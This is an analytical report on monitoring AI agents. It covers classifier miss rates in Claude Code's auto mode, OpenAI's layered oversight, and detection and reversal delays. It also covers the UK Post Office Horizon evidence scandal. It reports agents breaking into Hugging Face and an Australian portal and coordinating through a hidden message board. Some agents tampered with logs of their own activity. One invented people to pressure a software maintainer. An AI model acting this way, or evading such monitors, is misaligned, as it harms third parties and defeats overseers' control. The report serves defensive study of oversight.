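In Claude Code's monitor, called auto mode, a language model classifier replaces a person's approval of each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were approving 93% of requests and tended to stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its permission requests.

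A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because if 97% of requests were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Experiments with requests that people should have refused provide better evidence of carelessness.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block an action when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

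| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Missed out of 52 real harmful actions | Missed out of 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the harmful actions. In the million-action example, the fast filter alone would flag about two additional harmful actions and about 76,000 additional harmless ones.

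The 17% miss rate is probably the most informative figure, because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted without its users' authorisation. But the sample has only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Across that range, the monitor in the million-action example would flag between 13 and 17 harmful actions.

The true miss rate may be even higher. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss.

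In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), both Claude and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Errors shared by Anthropic's models could explain this, although a vague request can mislead people too. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

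When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. The user is brought in after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually requires one more attempt by Claude instead of five minutes of a reviewer's time. This makes a false-alarm rate of 0.4% much more tolerable than it would be if a person had to examine every alarm.

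### What the monitor reads

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's text or the tool results. This prevents Claude from persuading the classifier that an action is safe, and keeps out instructions planted in files or web pages. When Anthropic added Claude's text and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on the real harmful actions. A version that read only tool calls missed fewer of those actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

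*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, suggests that monitors do worse without access to the agent's reasoning. Monitors that read only the reasoning did significantly better than those that read only the actions and final answers, and monitors that read everything did better still. The two companies' results are compatible if they concern different kinds of misbehaviour. An overeager agent may produce text that makes an unauthorised action sound reasonable, while an agent with a hidden aim may reveal it in its reasoning but not in its actions.

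Models' reasoning may become less useful to monitors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor in some cases than GPT-6 Astra's. METR has found that a monitor's accuracy depends on how capable it is relative to the agent, so operators should remeasure the miss rate whenever they replace either model.

### Different tests, different miss rates

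Auto mode's miss rate has ranged from under 6% to over 80%, depending on the test:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | Not reported | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 trials | 11% |
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
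| Outside stress test | 142 | 81% |

Some of the variation may come from changes to auto mode during 2026. Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the classifier on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because these attacks were new to Anthropic, the result is good evidence of a general improvement, but Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use.

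The worst result comes from a study that the website besthub.dev summarises in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Researchers gave Claude Code four tasks in 32 versions each. The resulting 128 scenarios differed in how risky they were and how much an action could affect. Auto mode blocked only 27 of 142 unauthorised actions, and it also blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The classifier was not responsible for all the misses. The reported rates imply that 91 of the unauthorised actions reached it, and that standing rules let the other 51 through. The first two parts of the formula then give:

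0.64 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.19

A perfect classifier would have caught 64% of the unauthorised actions instead of 19%, and catching the rest would have required checking more actions. But more than half of the actions in this test were unauthorised, a much higher share than in ordinary use. Claude Opus also labelled the actions, so the results may contain some shared errors even though people verified its labels. The study is better evidence that auto mode can do badly on difficult tasks than of how often it fails in practice.

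The number of actions a monitor blocks doesn't show how many of them were harmful. Anthropic reports that the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and describes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. The classifier could therefore have produced Gusto's figure without stopping anything harmful. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out.

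A test's attacks can also be too weak to measure a monitor's contribution. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks ten times each on several models, using planted instructions meant to make the agent leak data or commit fraud. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% succeeded, or about 2 in 2,160, so auto mode had very little left to prevent.

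The same tests are more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without it and 5.83% of the time with it, so Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### What people would have caught

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise let Claude act without any checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure. To compare auto mode with ordinary review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

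The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 trials (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's performance did not change with session length. For an operator whose reviewers face 240 alarms for each real one, the decline in human performance probably matters more than the average.

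These testers had less to lose than most users, because they were not working on their own code and a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. A developer looking after a live customer database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured auto mode, which it was about to make the default. But the gap is so large that ordinary users would be unlikely to close it, even if they did somewhat better in real work.

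The counts also show whether people and the classifier made independent errors. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The full results are therefore:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those that it allowed (6 of 116). Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, as Littlewood and Rushby's account of difficulty would predict. If either could block a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught about 90.5%. Adding a tired reviewer to every request would therefore have improved safety very little in this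 study.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

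### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors the agents that its staff use and the models it is training, mostly by reviewing transcripts of what they did. It described the system for its internal coding agents in March 2026, and set out an expanded version in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The new system has four automated layers, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the first three work:

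1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the numbers inside the model as it runs. They accept some false alarms in order to miss less.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception or unauthorised actions.
3. An investigative agent reconstructs what happened from the available transcripts, and can write and run code to examine evidence.

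The last layer automates further investigation. Sequential layers reduce false alarms because each one can dismiss what the previous one flagged, but each can also dismiss a real problem. If four layers each pass on 95% of harmful actions and err independently, only 81% reach a person. Correlated errors would do less damage here than in a panel, because four layers that made exactly the same mistakes would miss only the first layer's 5%.

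OpenAI also takes a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear and sends it for further review. This can reveal misses that the operator would otherwise never learn about, but it works slowly when harmful actions are rare. In the million-action example, the monitor passes about three of the harmful actions it covers, and a 5% sample has a 14% chance of including any of them. The next reviewer also has to recognise that the action is harmful, and may miss the same kinds of action as the probes.

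The sampling does not apply to the largest training runs or to internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Transcripts from both skip the probes and go straight to the language model, which reviews them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

OpenAI now claims broader monitoring coverage than it did in the summer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system now covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking but less capable than Astra.

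Those figures have different denominators from the one that the outside evaluators, Rein and Kaufman (2026), used over the summer. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, they set out to estimate the monitored share of all agentic inference, the computation that models perform when they work as agents. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 600,000 of them through its coding tool. If its monitor covers all of those and 85% of the rest, the company could truthfully report coverage of either 100% of coding traffic or 94% of all agent actions.

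OpenAI's published tests of the system include recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and attempts by testers to find weaknesses. The Tribune reports that the upgraded monitor raised an alert in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The monitor needed to pass that test, but OpenAI's engineers already knew about the incident when they improved the monitor. Measuring its miss rate would require harmful actions that they had not seen while building it, like the attacks that Apollo withheld from Anthropic.

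## How quickly a monitor notices, and whether the harm can be undone

A monitor that correctly identifies a harmful action may still do so too late for anyone to undo it. Three lengths of time matter:

- The detection delay (D) runs from the action until someone able to respond learns of it.
- The response time (R) is how long that person then takes to decide what to do and do it.
- The reversal window (T) runs from the action until its harm becomes irreversible.

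A response can undo the harm only if:

D + R < T

An alarm doesn't end the detection delay if it goes to an engineer who has no authority to stop the agent, or to an inbox that nobody checks over the weekend.

Reviewing actions afterwards can therefore replace checking them beforehand only if D + R is reliably shorter than T, or if someone can compensate for the loss. If the operator promises to refund every wrong payment and has the money to do so, the firm can tolerate some payments it will never recover, but a refund can't make up for publishing a patient's diagnosis.

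### A payment the bank can recall for 24 hours

Suppose the firm's bank will reverse any payment up to 24 hours after it is made. The agent pays bills around the clock, and a bookkeeper reviews its log at 9 every morning. She needs two hours to find the bad payments and get the bank to act, so she can recover only payments that are less than 22 hours old when she starts.

Her average detection delay is about 12 hours, but a payment the agent makes between 9 and 11 in the morning is too old by the next review. If the agent makes 100 bad payments a month, spread evenly over day and night, the firm loses about 8 of them even if she recognises every one. If she works only Monday to Friday, it loses about 35, because most of the weekend's payments are too old by Monday morning. The firm should plan for the longest delay instead of the average. A second review at 5 every afternoon, weekends included,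 would cut the longest delay to 16 hours and save all 100.

More frequent reviews help only if the log contains some sign of the mistake, and the payment to the fake paper merchant left none. If the real merchant waits 30 days before chasing its unpaid invoice, the mistake goes unnoticed for 30 days, however often the bookkeeper reads the log. A real fraudster would also try to move the money on immediately, so there may be much less time to reverse the payment than the bank's official deadline allows.

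### A secret on a public website

A published secret has no fixed deadline. Suppose the agent posts a confidential document on a public website, and people who would copy it arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that nobody has copied the document after t minutes is:

e^(−t/10)

If software removes the document after one minute, there is a 90% chance that nobody has a copy. If a person has to read an alert first and takes 11 minutes, the chance is 33%, and after an hour it is about 0.2%. Unless the website records who read the page, the firm won't know whether anyone has a copy.

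A password is easier to deal with because the firm can replace it. The old one stays public but no longer opens anything. The reversal window therefore lasts until someone uses the password, which may happen quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, one of the company's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on 10 July, and agents began compromising Hugging Face's production systems the next day. A trade secret or a diagnosis can't be replaced, so the only reliable protection is a check before publication.

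### Approve, interrupt, delay or review

An operator can place the check at four points, with different costs.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before execution | Any bad action that the approver recognises, even an irreversible one | Someone's time for every action. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 payments take 83 hours a month |
| Interception during execution | The remaining steps of a task that has started to go wrong | Interrupted work after a false alarm, and sometimes a half-finished task |
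| Delayed execution | Bad actions that someone spots and cancels before the delay ends | Every action happens later, including the good ones |
| Review afterwards | Repeated mistakes, and harm that is still reversible | Little disruption, but the firm bears any harm that becomes final before the review |

Operators have tried to reduce the work of approval by letting software handle routine cases. The New Claw Times (2026) reports that interruptions fell 200-fold when OpenAI replaced human approval of its coding agent's low-risk actions with automatic review. According to The Indian Express, METR has described a monitor that pauses a test when an agent proposes a harmful-looking action, and refers the action to a person.

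Interception works best against harm that takes many steps. A monitor has many chances to stop an intrusion that takes thousands of actions over several days, but only one chance to stop a single wrong payment. According to the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift, OpenAI's monitoring for long-running agents can pause a session partway through and alert the user. The user then has to deal with whatever the agent did before the pause.

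Delay is often the best compromise for payments. If the gateway holds each order for a time H before sending it to the bank, the condition becomes:

D + R < T + H

A four-hour hold would make the bookkeeper's daily review frequent enough, because it would give her 28 hours, and her longest delay and response time add up to 26. If she took weekends off, the hold would have to be longer than 50 hours, and some suppliers would complain. A 30-minute hold on posting the confidential document would let a person who needs 11 minutes cancel the post before anyone outside saw it. But a hold doesn't help if nobody looks at the order in the meantime, and it doesn't suit an action whose result the agent needs for its next step.

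The firm can apply different checks to different actions. It could require approval before the agent publishes anything, hold payments to new accounts for a day, and review small payments to established suppliers afterwards.

### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it.

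AISI's security team noticed an agent's unauthorised activity on the morning of 28 July, when network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so AISI may have taken about three days to notice the earliest actions. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring, and that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

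Much of what the agent left behind could be removed, and AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to delete it and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. But nobody could withdraw the messages people had already read.

The maintainer prevented the worst harm by refusing the code. The project's rule that a person must approve each change was a check before execution, and AISI had no part in it. If the maintainer had accepted the code at once, people might have installed it before AISI's alert. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

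### Two investigations of one break-in

OpenAI had several warnings about its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a day after agents had taken control of a server in the test environment, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

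The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so the monitor was fast enough, but the response failed. Staff may have expected a hacking test to produce activity that looked like hacking, which would have made the alert easy to dismiss. A rule set in advance would have left less to their judgement. For example, it could have required them to stop any run in which an agent gained control of a system outside its task. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now wants clear thresholds for intervention and the ability to halt a run that crosses them.

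Information also failed to reach the people who could direct the response. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July alert were unaware of the message board and its significance, although their colleagues had seen agents using it in May. By the definition above, that sighting did not end the detection delay, because those colleagues could not direct the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

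The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role while investigating a separate problem. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests inside OpenAI's systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies' records matched, and nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

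By then, the responders could mainly limit further damage. Hugging Face had replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the systems the models had taken over. The earlier clean-up had left behind material from previous activity, which agents in a separate test had used to regain administrator access on 19 July. Nobody could restore the secrecy of four private code repositories that agents had downloaded, or of some private data that one agent had copied into a public dataset.

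The tests had not used the automatic reviewer from OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That supports using such a reviewer during tests, but only if it can block actions itself or staff respond to its alerts, because staff had failed to respond to alerts in June.

### Eighty-three days before an email

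Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Nobody in the government noticed, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records weeks later, during the review it began after the Hugging Face breach.

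Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a detailed timeline from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The delay had four parts:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw it | Almost 36 hours |
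| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the government, and the portal stayed online for more than 88 days. OpenAI knew in August, but only Services Australia could take the portal offline, so in practice the detection delay lasted until the agency's staff saw the email. OpenAI had sent it to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. A phone call might have saved a day and a half, and sending the email in mid-August would have saved about four weeks.

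The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, retrieved non-public data and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything, and Services Australia searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done more. Services Australia could still delete the test file and close the security flaw, but it could not undo the agent's access to the data. That access seems to have caused little harm. The greater risk was that somebody else might find the same flaw while the portal was still online. If the agent had copied patients' records and published them on 19 June, even an email the next morning would have come too late to keep them private.

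Companies have a reason to investigate before they notify anyone, because a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But they can send a brief first notice and admit what they don't yet know. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, praises Hugging Face's notice of 16 July for this. In it, the company reported access to limited internal data and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July.

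OpenAI has since accepted the argument for early notice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then, the company was already reporting faster, although it had still taken at least 91 days to detect that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website. The access happened in June, and the company discovered it on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

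### Reconstructing the agents' work

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July. According to its account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered the agents' logs from an outside service where the agents had run code, then matched the actions to Hugging Face's own records. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, and the investigators deciphered most of these with an openly available AI model. The Record reports that the investigators had also tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis. A firm would benefit from checking before an incident whether its tools can be used to analyze evidence of an attack.

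METR and Redwood used OpenAI's records to reconstruct how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them joined the attack. A reviewer who read one agent's log at a time could easily have missed this. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that no agent looked suspicious on its own and that the danger emerged only in the group as a whole. He also said that roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, which is another reason to compare several sources.

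METR used $400,000 of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis covered only 26 June to 13 July.

OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity is far larger. Arent, who attended the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, noted that OpenAI had already examined over 7 billion records of agents' runs, using over 3 million hours of processor time. That averages about a second and a half per run, so most runs probably received only a quick automated screening. By October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said the work could take months. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

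Reading a transcript with an AI model should cost about the same in June as in October, but only the June reading could have stopped the agent, which is a strong argument for spending the money on live monitoring. However, OpenAI's investigators could search more effectively in the autumn because they knew what kinds of behaviour to look for. A live monitor in June might not have flagged the Medicare transcript. Operators therefore need to keep logs long enough to search them again when they learn of a new kind of misbehaviour, even if a monitor has already checked every action.

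The review has also allowed other organisations to begin their own investigations. OpenAI had notified more than 100 of them by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). On 16 November, California sued the company over its testing of AI models. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the state alleges that some of the intrusions reached employees' personal data and that most had not been public before. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It has added more ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response system.

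## Software records as evidence in court and in regulation

If California's case against OpenAI reaches trial, the court will have to decide how much the company's own records prove. Courts have long made such decisions about ordinary software. Some of the most damaging mistakes came in Britain, where courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices because an accounting system called Horizon reported that money was missing.

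### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Sub-postmasters run post office branches, often inside their own shops, under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, which the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied. The system worked like this:

1. Staff entered each sale, benefit payment and cash delivery at the counter.
2. Horizon used the entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold.
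3. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the totals.
4. If the count was lower than the calculation, Horizon showed the difference as a shortfall.

A shortfall could mean theft or a mistake at the counter, but Horizon's calculation could also be wrong. In 2015, a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't respond as she expected, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries. Its records therefore showed £32,000 received, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The record of the cash sent out showed a single delivery of £8,000, so comparing the two records would reveal the error.

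The Post Office usually treated a shortfall as a debt. Sub-postmasters could not dispute the figure within Horizon and had to accept the accounts before the branch could start its next period. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not match the cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions for correcting it. The Post Office charged her with theft although its investigator had found no evidence of it, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

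The Post Office could bring such cases itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, counts 736 people prosecuted on Horizon evidence over almost 15 years, and totals that include other prosecutors are higher. A 2024 law overturned about 900 convictions, according to Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, and more than 100 people had already won appeals. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, estimated that courts had convicted about 1,000 people, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. A government department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*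 (2026).

The number of prosecutions should have been a warning. The Post Office prosecuted about 50 people a year on Horizon evidence. In the seven years before Horizon, an average of six sub-postmasters or staff were convicted each year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Either Horizon was revealing previously unnoticed thefts, or it was creating shortfalls. The Post Office could have tested this by checking a sample of shortfalls against records from outside Horizon.

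### What the High Court found

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, arguing that Horizon was unreliable and had caused unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office replied that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause, and it counterclaimed, including for fraud. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court ruled largely in the sub-postmasters' favour on Horizon's reliability. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the version used until 2010 was not remotely robust, that its replacement was better but still had significant faults, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable.

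These findings were about the system. The parties settled before the court could decide what had caused each claimant's shortfall, and nobody may ever know what caused many of the older ones.

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the court also examined remote access to the system. For years, the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transactions remotely. In the earlier version of Horizon, an entry they inserted could look as if it came from the branch. Fujitsu's logs of its most powerful user accounts went back only to 2009, and until 2015 they showed when someone logged on but not what they changed.

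A sub-postmaster with a full printout of her branch's transactions therefore could not have shown which were hers. The records that might have helped her belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* stresses that the Post Office knew of bugs and did not disclose them to the people it accused. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office had treated a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a certain loss, and had in effect left defendants to prove there was no loss.

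### Presuming that the computer worked

A rule of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer's record as proof of its contents only if the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate, and that the computer had either been working properly or had only faults that could not have affected the record.

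In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 courts applied a common law presumption instead. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume the computer was working correctly at the relevant time. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove it was working.

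The Law Commission supported the change partly because section 69 had become harder to satisfy as the volume of computer evidence grew, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. The Commission also accepted the view that most computer errors are obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Prosecutors welcomed the change. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office told the Commission the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

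The main argument for the presumption is still that many cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Almost every prosecution now uses some computer evidence, and courts handle large numbers of routine driving cases that depend on it. The government made this argument in 2024 when it resisted a change. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that if computer evidence is so widespread, the law can hardly leave it unexamined (Hansard, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

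The other argument, that computers are usually right, is true but is weak evidence about the cases that reach court. Suppose that each year, among 10,000 branches, a software fault creates a large false shortfall at 10 and thieves take similar sums from another 10. The software's figures are right at 99.9% of branches, yet half of the large shortfalls are false. A prosecutor who looks only at branches with large shortfalls has selected the cases where a fault is most likely. The court needs to know how often a fault would produce this kind of record compared with how often a crime would.

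The strongest objection to the presumption is that defendants need the operator's records to rebut it. A sub-postmaster could report that the figures made no sense, but others held the fault reports, program code and access logs. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, states that courts often refuse to order disclosure when a party disputes computer evidence, and that defendants need more resources to challenge prosecutors' claims of reliability. A defendant may therefore have to show signs of a fault to get the records that would reveal it.

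The Ministry of Justice is right that changing the presumption that computers work correctly would not stop a party from misleading the court. In its press release, the ministry blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. But it also accepts that a change could put more onus on the party supplying the evidence and help defendants question it.

Restoring section 69 would probably not be enough on its own, because a duty to show that a computer worked achieves little if the court accepts a general assurance. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills although she was not a computer expert. A Post Office employee might likewise have vouched for Horizon. Section 69 also still applied in 1998, when Patricia Owen was convicted of stealing £6,000. She had used Capture, a simpler program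 that some branches had before Horizon, and investigators have since found a "reasonable likelihood" that it caused shortfalls. Her case has gone to the Court of Appeal.

### Where reform stands

In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry asked whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed that any reform cover evidence "generated by software" but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Such a reform would cover accounting systems and automated fraud detection, but not text messages, emails between people, photographs, breathalyser readings or reports of a phone's contents.

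An AI agent's records would be hard to sort this way. A harness that copies a tool call into a log seems to be recording it, while the model's summary of its work is plainly generated. But the log deserves scrutiny too, because a recording program can leave things out, as SWE-agent did with rejected tool calls. An email from an agent is also not quite a communication between people. A better question would be whether a software fault could have made the record false in a way that matters to the case.

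PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, responded that the prosecution should carry the burden of proof, with three tiers of scrutiny. The tiers could address much of the objection about cost, because a court could spend less time on a familiar device than on a new and complex system.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In March, she proposed a more flexible rule that would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal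 courts run cases. The bill became the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

It isn't clear that procedural rules can change the presumption about computers. Minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) for its June meeting record its view that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also common law, so the committee might reach the same conclusion about it. Rules could still require earlier disclosure, which would help defendants more than changing the formal burden while leaving the records with the prosecution. The committee's minutes for March and June list no item on computer evidence. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption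 on computer evidence*.

Other countries are stricter. According to a summary Arbuthnot read out from the minister's letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. But proof that a record is unaltered would not have exposed the false deliveries at Dalmellington, because the records were already false when Horizon created them. Testing the system is more relevant to that kind of error.

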